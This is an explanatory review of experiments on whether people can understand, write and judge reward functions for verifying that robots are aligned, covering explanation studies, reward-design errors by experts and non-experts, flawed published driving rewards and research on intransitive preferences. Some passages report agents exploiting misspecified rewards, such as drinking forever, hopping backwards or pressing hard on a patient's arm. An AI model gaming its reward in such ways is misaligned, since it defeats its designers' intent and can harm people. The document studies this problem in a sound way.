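| Setting | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and best demonstration | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid with steadily falling rewards | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23, not significant |
| Colours with continuous rewards | −0.47 | Weak, not significant | 0.24, not significant |
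| Colours with sudden jumps | −0.40 | Weak, not significant | 0.18, not significant |

When the researchers combined the two reward functions in each survey and allowed for differences between participants, the link between complexity and workload was significant in both surveys. On the grids, each 0.1 increase in distortion was associated with a drop of about 0.09 in feature ranking and 0.22 in best demonstration. With the colours, the link between distortion and best demonstration was still not significant.

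These correlations show how scores changed as explanations got worse, but not how many people understood a good explanation well enough to approve a robot.

In the grid survey, the heat map covered the same squares that participants had to cross, so they could trace a path on it. In the colour survey, they had to read the map, remember what each colour was worth, and apply those values to a separate grid. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that the weak results may be due partly to this extra step and partly to some participants finding the best path by guessing. The extra step matters for testing because an operator with a settings screen also has to take it, applying the weights on the screen to the puddle in the corridor.

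The researchers also saw some signs that smoothly varying rewards are easier to abstract than rewards that jump. A single wet tile on a dry floor is such a jump, but distortion is averaged over all tiles, so a rare hazard adds little to it. Suppose a floor has 50 bare tiles worth −1 each, 49 carpeted tiles worth −3 each, and one wet tile worth −7. The two-group explanation with the least distortion groups the wet tile with the carpet and shows them all at about −3.1. Its distortion is 0.16, compared with 0.99 for an explanation that shows the wet tile separately and combines everything else.

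A reader relying on the first explanation would expect the robot to take the short route in the wet-tile building, because three bare tiles and one tile at −3.1 total −6.1, while the long route scores −8. But the wet tile is actually worth −7, so the short route scores −10 and the robot takes the long one. An explanation can therefore be the most accurate of its size and still mislead readers about the only decision they wanted to check. Sanneman and colleagues' method could be adapted to give more weight to errors near important decisions, but someone would first have to specify which decisions are important.

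### Explanations of a game-playing agent

In Sanneman's experiments, the experimenters supplied the functions. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, studied an agent that had learned its expectations from rewards over 30,000 games, rather than having them written by hand. They recruited 124 students who had never taken an AI course and were not studying computer science. About 78% had at least ten hours' experience of real-time strategy games, in which players command forces on a map.

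The researchers built a simple game of this type. At each decision, the agent attacked one of four quadrants on a map. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points when it or friendly objects were harmed. Participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did and any explanation their group received. After doing this 14 times, they described in their own words how the agent made decisions.

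One kind of explanation used bars to show the future rewards that the agent expected from each action, divided into six types. The agent chose the action with the highest total. For example, it might expect +90 from damage to enemies and −60 from damage to friends if it attacks one fort, and +50 and −10 if it attacks another. The totals, 30 and 40, are enough to predict that it will attack the second fort. The bars also show that it is giving up some damage to enemies to protect its friends, a trade-off a tester would want to know about.

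The other kind of explanation was a saliency map, which highlighted the parts of the game that most affected the agent's estimates. One group saw the reward bars, one saw the saliency maps, one saw both and one saw neither.

The group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement over no explanation. The difference between all participants who saw reward bars and all who didn't was significant (p = 0.012), while the same comparison for saliency maps gave a weaker result (p = 0.086). Of the 46 participants who mentioned that the agent was trying to maximize its score, 36 had seen the bars.

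Better descriptions didn't clearly lead to better predictions. Success varied widely between decisions, and Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that any group improved over the 14 decisions, even though three of the four groups received an explanation after every prediction. The later decisions may have been harder, which could have hidden any learning. But the result fits the difficulty that Sanneman and colleagues found in getting from a reward function to a policy.

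*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the same experiment, also reports the participants' workload. The combined explanation, which had produced the best descriptions, imposed a disproportionately high mental load. In some situations, the people who saw it predicted the agent's next action worse than any other group. A tester who chose an explanation because it produced good descriptions might therefore choose one that makes people's predictions worse.

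They also discuss earlier studies of how people come to understand AI systems. Kulesza and colleagues found that users of a music recommender understood explanations of its features better than explanations of its process. Tullio and colleagues followed people for six weeks as they used a system that predicted whether their managers could be interrupted. Explanations corrected some misconceptions, but the overall structure of people's understanding stayed the same. If testers behave similarly, they could keep an early wrong idea about what a robot is for even after seeing a long list of correct weights.

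Reading the agent's reward estimates in the game showed that it expected large penalties for harming friendly objects, even when it was considering an attack on an enemy. Anderson and colleagues call this paranoia. They traced it to the training method: the agent sometimes acted at random to explore, and its estimates of future rewards took account of these random moves. After training, the agent appeared never to attack a friend unless it had no alternative, so someone who only watched it play would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

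Eight participants pointed out the paranoia, and all eight had seen the reward bars. The bars revealed something about the agent that its behaviour did not show. But if the four groups were about the same size, only around one in eight of the people who saw the bars mentioned it. More may have noticed it, since the researchers asked how the agent made decisions and didn't ask participants to look for faults. A tester would be looking for faults and might find more.

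Whether the agent should fail for this fault depends on the definition of alignment. If the agent behaves well in every situation, it is aligned, however strange its expectations are. The bars would have given the tester a reason to look for situations where the exaggerated penalties change the agent's behavior, such as a map where it avoids a worthwhile attack on an enemy.

### Reward functions without a list of weights

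Many robots learn a reward function as a neural network, which has no short list of features and weights to display. Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert, in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, propose showing people two short trajectories that start in the same situation, along with the network's average reward for each. In their example, a car that drives straight gets +4 and a car that swerves towards the next lane gets +2, so a person can guess that the function penalizes swerving. The researchers want such pairs to help people detect mismatches between the reward function and their own values.

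Wehner and colleagues, however, used neural networks as stand-ins for human readers. They trained the networks on 800 pairs from a simulated burning building, where a player rescues people and fights the fire. The software described each trajectory with 46 hand-chosen features, then predicted the rewards for pairs it hadn't seen. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the true rewards, so they accounted for no more than 36% of the variation.

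This shows that the pairs contain usable information about the reward function but, as Wehner and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that a person could extract it. Few people would study 800 examples, and a network can combine dozens of features at once, which people can't. The pairs that work best for a network may also not suit a person. For instance, shorter trajectories didn't reliably help the networks, but Wehner and colleagues caution that they might still help people.

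Even specialists find reward functions laborious to read. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between reward functions, sometimes with the help of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a score for how well a function's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's. Their workload was 1.5 times as high when they relied on the functions alone, and 82% preferred having the score. The sample was very small, but the participants had more practice at reading reward functions than most testers will have. The score made their work easier by replacing some of the reading with their own rankings of behaviour, so its reliability is limited by the reliability of those rankings.

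### Comparing the robot's values with one's own

In the experiments on understanding, the researchers supplied the reward function and graded the answers against it, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a participant could compare the function with their own values.

Sanneman and colleagues point out that the same metrics can also measure how well a robot has learned a person's values, if the person ranks the features and demonstrates the task according to what they themselves want. Sanneman intends this use for cases where nobody has direct access to the person's true reward function. A low score could then mean either that the robot has the wrong values or that the person's rankings and demonstrations misrepresent what they want. Experiments in which the experimenter supplies the reward function are much easier to interpret, because only the person can be wrong.

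A tester who knows their own values perfectly can still reach the wrong verdict by misreading the robot. Suppose a tester judges a robot on five decisions, and the robot is aligned only if it gets all five right. For each decision, the tester has a 90% chance of correctly reading whether the robot will do what they want, and the errors are independent. The first row of the table shows how often this tester reaches the wrong verdict. The second row is for a tester who is short of time, has a 50% chance of working through each decision, and assumes that the robot is right about any they skip.

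| How the tester reads | An aligned robot fails | A robot that gets one decision wrong passes |
|---|---|---|
| Works through every decision | 41% | 7% |
| Works through about half and assumes the rest are fine | 23% | 45% |

The careful tester mostly makes the safer mistake of rejecting good robots, while the hurried one passes almost half of the bad ones. The workload results therefore matter for verification as well as comfort, because more bad robots will pass if a long list of weights leads people to skip some of the work. The figures of 90% and one half are only illustrative, since neither Sanneman and colleagues nor Anderson and colleagues asked participants to judge whether a robot was aligned.

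An experiment could measure this by giving people values they are certain to know. The experimenters might pay each participant by a simple rule, such as deducting 1 penny for each tile the robot crosses and 10 more if the tile is wet, and then ask which of several robots they would accept. Any mistakes would come from reading or calculation, since the participants would know exactly what they wanted. If other participants judged the same robots by their own preferences, and their verdicts varied much more from day to day, the difference would suggest that unsettled values were also a source of error.

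Reading might also influence the values of a tester who hasn't settled them. Suppose a tester would accept any wet-tile penalty from 3 to 6. They will probably approve a robot whose settings screen shows 5, and also one whose screen shows 3.5. At the start of the wet-tile building, the first robot goes around the puddle and the second drives through it. The tester read both numbers correctly but found no mismatch, because they had no exact number of their own to compare them with.

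## Experiments on writing a reward function

A tester who writes a reward function has to supply a number for the wet-tile penalty, while one who approves the penalty on a settings screen does not need a number of their own in mind. Exact tests assume that the supplied number is close enough to give the right answers. Several experiments have checked whether people can write such a function when they already know what the robot is supposed to do. In the harder tasks, about half of the functions they wrote were wrong.

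### Thirty experts and a simple game

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) first surveyed 24 practitioners of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from rewards. Twenty-two (92%) had used trial and error on their most recent reward function, writing a function, training an agent on it, looking at the result and changing the function. Most judged the result by watching the trained agent, and only two scored example trajectories.

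Booth and colleagues then observed 30 experts from four US universities, most of them PhD students. Each had an hour to train an agent for a game called Hungry Thirsty, choosing the reward function, the learning algorithm and its settings. They could watch the agent play and see a graph of how well it was doing. The designers of the ten best agents would earn a $10 bonus.

The game takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. On each of 200 steps, the agent can move one square, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food, and only if the agent isn't thirsty. The agent is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten. After drinking, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. The aim is to spend as few steps hungry as possible.

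A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The simplest correct function gives 0 when the agent is hungry and 1 when it isn't, whether or not it is thirsty. Every available algorithm could learn from that function, but 97% of the experts used reward shaping, adding rewards for behaviour that seems likely to help, such as staying hydrated.

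Shaping is harmless if the best behaviour stays the same. To check whether it did, Booth and colleagues calculated the best behaviour under each expert's final function and compared it with the best behaviour under the simple one. A function was valid for a layout of food and water if both behaviours kept the agent fed for equally long. Twelve layouts are possible, and the experts knew the computer would choose one at random for each new agent.

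| Grid | Valid with food and water in adjacent corners | Valid with food and water in opposite corners |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 10 of 12 experts | 4 of 12 experts |
| 4 × 4 | 15 of 18 experts | 10 of 18 experts |
| Both | 25 of 30 (83%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

The other 16 experts (53%) wrote a function that failed to encode the task. With 30 participants, the true rate among similar experts could be from about 36% to 70%. But the standard was fair for judging testers, because any numbers that made the right behaviour best were acceptable, and an exact test requires the same of a tester.

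### Rating each state instead of adding up the rewards

Booth and colleagues recorded what the experts said as they worked and found a common cause of the failures. Most of the experts (83%) chose rewards by judging how good each state was compared with the others. But a learning algorithm maximizes total reward over the whole run, so a mildly good state that the agent can stay in may be worth more than an excellent one that is hard to reach. Only 30% of the experts mentioned anything like this.

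One expert (P25) reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and should get 1, being both was worst and should get −1, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The agent earns the most reward under the resulting function by drinking forever and never eating, even though the ranking sounds sensible.

| State | Simple correct function | P25's function | P23's function |
|---|---|---|---|
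| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

We can see why by adding up the rewards for one trip. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the 4 × 4 grid. The agent walks to the food without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps, gets thirsty, and walks back. By P25's numbers, and ignoring discounting, this comes to

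9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 + 9 × (−1) = 3.7.

The trip takes 28 steps. An agent that spends those steps drinking is always hungry but never thirsty, so it earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4. Under the simple function, the trip earns 10 and drinking earns 0.

This trip was also lucky, because the chance of walking nine steps without getting thirsty is only 0.9⁹, or about 39%. On most trips, the agent has to turn back before it has eaten anything, and it then loses 1 on every thirsty step.

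Booth and colleagues found that P23's function was valid with food and water in adjacent corners but not in opposite ones, so an error can depend on the layout. When food and water are three steps apart, a trip like the one above takes 16 steps and earns 11.35, while drinking for 16 steps earns 8. At nine steps apart, the lucky trip earns 14.05 and drinking for the same time earns 14, so even a few unlucky trips make drinking the better choice. P23's function rewards the agent for being hungry but not thirsty, even though P23 remarked during the session that this was a mistake because the agent would collect rewards at the water instead of looking for food.

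The same mistake would be easy to make with a delivery robot. A tester who thinks dry tiles are good and wet tiles are bad might give +1 for each dry tile and −10 for each wet one. Both judgments are reasonable, but a robot with this reward function would do best by driving around on dry tiles and never arriving.

### Fitting the reward to the algorithm

Booth and colleagues also found that 68% of the experts they could assess (15 of 22) had overfitted their reward function, meaning that it suited their own choice of algorithm or settings at the expense of others. They retrained agents on every function an expert had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted an expert as overfitting if some earlier function beat the final one with at least one algorithm by a set margin, equivalent to four more fed steps per 200-step run. By a second measure, which averaged performance over the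 three algorithms, 46% (11 of 24) had overfitted.

One expert, P28, chose numbers for three of the states and said of the fourth, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value." In that fourth state the agent is thirsty but not hungry, and the state deserves the full reward because the agent isn't hungry. P28's final function kept agents fed for fewer than two steps per run on average, while one P28 had tried and dropped kept them fed for about seven.

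Overfitting matters less to a tester than to someone training a robot. The robot in a verification test has already learned, so a reward function that makes learning slow can still correctly identify the best behaviour. But trial and error could still mislead a tester who adjusts the weights until one robot trains well and then uses them to judge every other robot, because the weights would partly reflect how the first robot learns.

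This effect can be large. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents performed after training on them. They then lowered one setting, the discount factor (how much the agent values later rewards), from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. An agent's success in training is therefore poor evidence that its reward function describes the task correctly.

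### People without training in AI

If experts do this badly, other people might do worse. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) compared two ways for non-experts to tell a robot what to do. A goal is a list of facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is at the desk". In this study, a reward function is a table of scores for taking particular actions while particular facts are true. For example, the robot might get 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

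The main experiment on writing had 15 participants, ten of whom had never taken an AI course. They worked on three tasks: a robot moving a suitcase around a workspace, a robot stacking blocks, and a battery-powered car collecting a passenger. Each task had six or seven facts and four or five actions. Participants watched a video of the robot's behaviour, then wrote a goal and a reward function that would produce it; the order varied between people. A reward function counted as correct if the best behaviour under it matched the video.

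Participants did worse with goals, although Rani and colleagues had expected them to do better. The main reason was that participants listed facts that had been true only partway through the video. Someone who had seen the robot pick up the suitcase and put it down again might include "the robot is holding the suitcase", which would make the whole goal impossible. The researchers therefore ran two follow-up studies. In one, the videos showed when facts stopped being true. In the other, participants wrote rewards only for facts, not for actions.

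| Study | Participants | Correct goals | Correct reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study, three tasks | 15 | 8 of 45 (18%) | 21 of 45 (47%) |
| Clearer videos, three tasks | 5 | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Rewards for facts alone, suitcase task only | 15 | 10 of 15 (67%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |

Rani and colleagues conclude that non-experts write reward functions about as well as they write goals, and better than people generally assume. The follow-up studies support the first claim, although one of them had only five participants. But participants in the main study did badly at both, especially goals, and even in the follow-ups a third of the reward functions were wrong. A tester with a one-in-three chance of writing the wrong function couldn't rely on the resulting test.

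Some of the functions that counted as correct would also be of little use to a tester. Four of the 21 in the main study were underspecified, meaning that other behaviours scored as well as the one in the video. At the extreme, any robot would pass a test built from a function that gives 0 to everything. Excluding these four functions lowers the success rate to 17 of 45, or 38%.

Participants found rewards harder to write than goals. On scales from 0 to 20, they rated the mental demand at 12.7 for rewards and 9.4 for goals, and the effort at 12.3 for rewards and 9.9 for goals. Rewards also took about 1.8 times as long to write. Afterwards, 87% said goals were easier, and 73% said goals were more intuitive.

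Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They rated their own performance at 14.2 for goals and 10.2 for rewards (assuming a higher number means better, as the other results suggest), even though they got more than twice as many reward functions right as goals. So a tester's feeling that they have expressed their wishes clearly may be weak evidence that they have.

Another 15 people did the reverse task. They read a goal or reward function and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for reward functions, and the difference was not statistically significant. Random guessing would have scored 33%.

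This is the most encouraging result for the claim that testers can read a robot's reward function, and suggests that reading is easier than writing. But the participants only had to recognize the right behaviour among three options, whereas those in Sanneman's experiments had to work out the best behaviour themselves. Having options may also explain part of the gap between 91% and 47%, since the writers did not have three reward functions to choose from.

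### Comparing the two studies

The tasks in the two studies were so different that the success rates can't be used to compare experts with non-experts. The results seem to conflict because the rate was 47% both for experts with the hardest layout and for non-experts in the main study, but this match is a coincidence.

| | Booth and colleagues | Rani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the functions | People with experience of reinforcement learning | Mostly people who had never taken an AI course |
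| How they learned what the robot should do | A written aim and rules | A video of the right behaviour |
| Role of chance | The agent gets thirsty at random | None |
| Can the agent get stuck in a loop? | Yes, for instance by drinking forever | No |
| What the function had to get right | Behaviour in 12 layouts | One trajectory in each task |

The difference in loops probably matters most. P25's reward function failed because the agent could collect 0.3 repeatedly. Rani and colleagues point out that the robots in their tasks can't get stuck in loops, so their participants had much less opportunity to make this mistake. They also describe their scenarios as simple enough for people to list every fact, and call their findings preliminary.

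A tester's job is closer to the Hungry Thirsty task, because a robot has to behave well in every situation, not just along one path. For example, a wet-tile penalty of 6 would match a video of the delivery robot taking the long route, but a robot with that penalty that starts right beside the puddle drives through it.

Experience may still help, but the two studies don't show how much, because nobody has given the same tasks to experts and non-experts. The studies do show that experience isn't enough to prevent serious mistakes in a game with only four numbers to choose.

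### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Participants in both experiments were paid and had little to lose by getting a function wrong. Researchers who publish a reward function have more time and more at stake. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications in which reinforcement learning systems learned to drive, and studied ten of them closely, usually by corresponding with their authors.

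Driving is difficult to score because a complete reward function would have to weigh progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, comfort, and the interests of pedestrians and other drivers. Knox and colleagues therefore developed eight checks for obvious faults in a reward function, rather than trying to write the correct one. One check is to find two trajectories that everybody would rank the same way and test whether the reward function ranks them that way too. For example, everybody would rather a car stayed parked than drove halfway to its destination and crashed.

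Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give a simple example of a reward function that scores a crash above staying parked. A car gets +1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. If it makes four steps of progress and then crashes, its total is 3, while a parked car gets 0. Of the nine published reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven scored the crash above the parked car.

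Another of the nine functions that Knox lists, by Min and colleagues, can give a car that crashes a higher total than one that arrives safely. It gives a car (v − 40)/40 on each step, where v is its speed in km/h, between 40 and 80, and subtracts 10 for a collision. A car travelling at 80 gets 1 per step, so it can crash after 11 steps and still have a total of 1. A car that travels at 40 for the whole journey and arrives safely gets 0, if neither car overtakes or changes lanes.

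The remaining two functions score the parked car above the crash, but they still have to set an acceptable risk. Knox and colleagues measure this risk by finding the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected total. If arriving is worth 10, crashing −50 and staying parked 0, and the car arrives with probability p, then the two options are equal when

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, so p = 5/6.

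This function therefore favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. Very few people would accept that risk, though the function can look cautious because its penalty for a crash is five times its reward for an arrival.

One of the two published functions, by Isele and colleagues, is for crossing intersections. It gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step. Without the step penalty, driving and waiting would score the same if one attempt in 11 ended in a crash. The penalty makes waiting worse, so driving can still score higher when crashes are more frequent than that. If an intersection is 50 metres across, one crash in 11 crossings is about one every half-kilometre. Knox compares the published functions with American drivers, among whom even drunk 16- and 17-year-olds drive much further between crashes.

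These functions are better evidence of how experts write rewards in practice than of what they value, so it would be unfair to conclude that the researchers think crashes are acceptable. They wrote the functions to train cars in simulation, and many of the rewards were there to help the software learn. Knox and colleagues found this practice, called shaping, in 13 of the 19 publications, including rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and for not changing lanes. All eight research teams that described their design process had used trial and error.

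The distinction between a training reward and a statement of values is important for verification. None of the eight closely studied publications that used shaping separated it explicitly from the true reward. A tester who used one of these published reward functions could fail a car for staying parked and pass one that crashes. A penalty for changing lanes would also count against a car that moved over to give a pedestrian more room.

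### Rewards written by language models

Large language models can now do much of the writing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a benchmark published in October 2026, covers methods in which a model writes reward functions as code, trains agents on them and revises the code based on the results. According to the benchmark, rewards from these methods typically score far higher than human-written ones. Such methods could spare a tester the arithmetic that P25 got wrong.

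A high score indicates good behavior only if the scoring rule is good. The benchmark includes simulated humanoid robots, for which designers had written reference rewards to score walking and crawling. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reference reward, but the two researchers who rated them found all nine unnatural. To check whether training was the cause, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both scored about as well as the trained ones.

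In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The reference reward measured whether the robot scratched the itch but evidently didn't penalize force enough. A tester who relied on a language model could have the same problem, because the model can only improve a function by some standard, which the tester still has to supply or approve.

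### A separate reward for each environment

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, observed that designers often break a robot's behaviour in one environment while fixing it in another. They let people write a separate reward function for each environment, so that each function had to work in only one, and used software to infer a common function from them.

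The software doesn't average the numbers. It treats each function as evidence about the true one, on the assumption that the behaviour it produces in its own environment is good there. If θ* stands for the true weights, the probability that a designer writes weights θ̃ in environment M is proportional to

exp(β R(ξ; θ*)),

where ξ is the best trajectory in M under the written weights θ̃, and R(ξ; θ*) is its reward under the true weights. The number β says how reliable the designer is. The software multiplies the probabilities for all the environments and finds which true weights would best explain everything the designer wrote.

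Suppose a designer writes a wet-tile penalty of 6 for a building where the dry route is four tiles longer, and 9 for a building where it is 12 tiles longer. Both functions can produce the right route, even though 6 and 9 can't both be the exact penalty. The first sends the robot around the puddle, which is right if the true penalty is above 4. The second sends it through, which is right if the true penalty is below 12. If the designer is reliable, the true penalty is therefore probably between 4 and 12. If every value in that range was equally likely beforehand, the software will plan with the average, 8.

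Ratner and colleagues tested the method on 30 people with a grid world and 60 people with a simulated robot arm, which had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Participants used sliders to set the weights, both for a separate function in each environment and for a single function covering all the environments. Across the two experiments, writing separate functions took 51% less time on average than writing a single one. The common function derived from the separate ones also lost 70% less reward in new environments, and participants rated writing separate functions as much easier.

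Part of this improvement could have come from the software's inference rather than from writing the functions separately. To check, Ratner and colleagues also applied the inference to the functions that people had written for all the environments together. Those functions improved, but the ones written separately still did significantly better.

The advantage of writing a separate reward function for each environment, rather than a common one, was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With only two, the trade-offs were easy with either method, and with all five, each separate function was as hard to write as the common one. The time saved was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, although the separate functions still performed better.

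People also spent less time on an environment when a wider range of weights would produce the right behaviour in it. This fits the theory of exact tests, where a tester needs less precise knowledge if the boundaries between one best behaviour and another are far apart. But environments with a wide range of acceptable weights also reveal less about the true weights. In the experiments, reward functions inferred from these environments lost more reward in new ones.

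A tester could use the same method to build an answer key, since approximate numbers for several familiar buildings are easier to supply than exact numbers for all of them. But the method wouldn't correct a function like P25's, which produces the wrong behaviour in the environment it was written for, because the software would treat endless drinking as evidence of what P25 wanted. The participants in Ratner's experiments could avoid such mistakes because they could see the trajectory their weights produced and adjust the sliders until it looked right.

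*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) first helps people identify the outcomes they care about, then uses preference queries to narrow down the weights on those outcomes. People don't have to set the weights themselves, but the weights are only as reliable as their answers to the queries.

### Translating somebody else's task

The experimenters decided what the robot should do in all three sets of experiments. Booth's participants had a written aim, Rani's had a video, and Ratner's had a trajectory to reproduce. The participants didn't need to want these outcomes themselves. For example, a person who doesn't care whether a simulated agent eats can still assign a reward of 0 when it is hungry and 1 when it is fed.

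The experiments therefore test whether people can translate a known intention into numbers, not whether they know their own intentions. Ratner and colleagues list this as a limitation and explain that they supplied the trajectory because people might otherwise have disagreed about what counted as success. An experiment on testers' own values would have to allow that disagreement, so the researchers would have no correct function to compare the answers with.

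People might do better or worse with their own values. They have lived with wet floors for years, whereas Booth's participants had known the rules of Hungry Thirsty for less than an hour. But those participants could look at a graph of how often the agent was fed, while a tester has no such measure of how well a robot satisfies their values and can only watch it and decide whether they like what it does.

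The driving researchers come closest to writing down aims of their own. Knox and colleagues could find faults in the researchers' reward functions because everyone ranks a parked car above a crashed one. But people don't agree on how many seconds of delay a wider gap between cars is worth. If a tester writes 5 seconds, nobody else can tell whether that is a mistake or what the tester wants.

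## Experiments on people's judgments of behaviour

Someone who can't write a reward function may still know which of two behaviours they prefer. The pilot in which Brown and colleagues answered their own preference queries was too small to show whether such choices come from a stable reward function. In larger experiments on this question, psychologists and roboticists have observed people who contradict themselves, misjudge their own habits, misunderstand how a robot's world works, or change strategy while working with a robot.

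Each of these findings could mean that the person has no single reward function, that they have one but don't know what it is, or that they know it but the method of interpreting their answers is flawed. The last problem is the least serious for a tester, because a better method could fix it.

### Choices that form a cycle

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce choices that were inconsistent with any ranking. He offered Harvard undergraduates five gambles for real money. Gamble a paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less and had a slightly better chance of winning, up to gamble e, which paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. Each gamble's card gave the payoff as a number but showed the probability only as the black part of a disc.

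Tversky expected some students to overlook the small difference between neighbouring discs and choose the larger payoff. Between a and e, however, the difference would be too large to overlook, and they would choose e, which was worth more on average ($1.83 against $1.46). He screened 18 students, kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern, and offered them each pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. One student chose like this:

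| Pair | More frequent choice | Times chosen out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | a | 15 |
| b and c | b | 17 |
| c and d | c | 16 |
| d and e | d | 17 |
| a and e | e | 17 |

Six of the eight students produced cycles like this one, always in the direction Tversky had predicted, and the cycles were statistically significant for five of them. One student accurately described how he chose, saying that he went by payoff when the gambles were close and by probability when they were far apart. When asked whether this could make his preferences intransitive, he said, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

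A tester could easily apply a similar rule to a delivery robot. Suppose they treat two routes as equally long if the lengths differ by three tiles or fewer, and then choose the drier one, but otherwise choose the shorter one. Route A has 4 tiles (3 wet), route B has 7 (2 wet), and route C has 10 (1 wet). The tester prefers B to A and C to B because they are drier, but A to C because it is much shorter. These preferences form a cycle like the one in the pilot section, so no reward function can produce them.

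If people really choose this way, the tester doesn't have a reward function, so more careful questioning wouldn't reveal one. The tester does have a definite rule of another kind, and may even be able to state it.

However, Tversky chose both the gambles and the students to make cycles likely, and he said he wasn't asking whether human preferences are transitive in general. The pattern also depended on how the options were spaced. When he gave the screening test to 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when he made the steps in probability larger, and 8 when he made the steps in payoff smaller. The number of cycles a tester produces could therefore depend partly on which routes the software compares.

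### Several rankings in one person

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that much of the apparent intransitivity is variability, meaning that people want different things at different times. They give the example of a student who meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice between two of three meeting places. She always picks the one nearer to where she has just taught, so her ranking is A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. Over the term, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle even though her ranking is consistent on any given day.

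Regenwetter and colleagues model such a person as drawing one ranking from a set each time they choose. This is called a mixture model, and it limits the percentages that can occur. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. If P(A, B) is the probability of choosing A over B, the first two comparisons must hold together with a probability of at least P(A, B) + P(B, C) − 1, so

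P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

The inequality has to hold whichever way round we label the three options. It gives different verdicts from a simple check of whether the majority choices form a cycle:

| Person | A over B | B over C | A over C | Left-hand side | Majority choices form a cycle? | Fits a mixture of rankings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser | 67% | 67% | 33% | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
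| Another adviser in the same paper | 90% | 90% | 70% | 1.10 | No | No |
| The tester from the pilot section who prefers C to A | 73% | 73% | 27% | 1.19 | Yes | No |

When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data, only one of the eight students broke these inequalities by more than chance could explain. The student in the earlier table broke six of the 20 inequalities that apply to five gambles, but the violations were too small to be significant (p = 0.34). Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened undergraduates, using updated versions of Tversky's gambles, a second set of cash gambles and a set with prizes such as coffees and paperbacks. Each participant made 818 choices. Of the 54 sets of results, only two broke the inequalities significantly, and both came from the same person. In simulations, the test detected violations about 77% of the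 time, so a weak test probably doesn't explain why so few appeared.

This supports transitivity, but it doesn't show that a tester has a reward function that stays the same while the test is in use. A person whose ranking changes with every question has transitive preferences at each moment but no fixed reward function to build a test from.

The adviser does have a reward function, because she always minimizes her walk. She seems to have three rankings only because her student recorded the names of the places but not where she had been teaching. When her starting point is included as a feature, a single reward function explains every choice, so the problem is in the measurement. If someone's rankings vary and no such feature explains them, then the assumption that the person has a reward function is wrong. Researchers can't tell these cases apart unless they think of the right feature to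 record.

Variability also makes repetition less useful. The adviser's choices are consistent within each day, but taking the majority answer to each repeated question would turn them into a cycle. Even a robot that always picked the nearest place would then fail her test.

The dispute about intransitivity is still open. Birnbaum's *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011) drew attention to the assumption that people draw a ranking at random for each choice, which might not be true of a tester who stays in the same mood for a whole session. Using Bayesian methods, Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (a co-author of the 2011 defence of transitivity) later found strong evidence against the mixture inequalities for three of Tversky's eight students.

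Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, then reanalysed Tversky's data with four replications. They compared two models in which people compare options one feature at a time, either ignoring differences below some threshold, as Tversky had suggested, or weighing every difference. For two-thirds of the participants about whom these models made a prediction, the best-fitting model was one that predicts majority cycles, and it fitted well. They also report that earlier Bayesian work on the replications found strong evidence against the mixture inequalities for about a quarter of participants.

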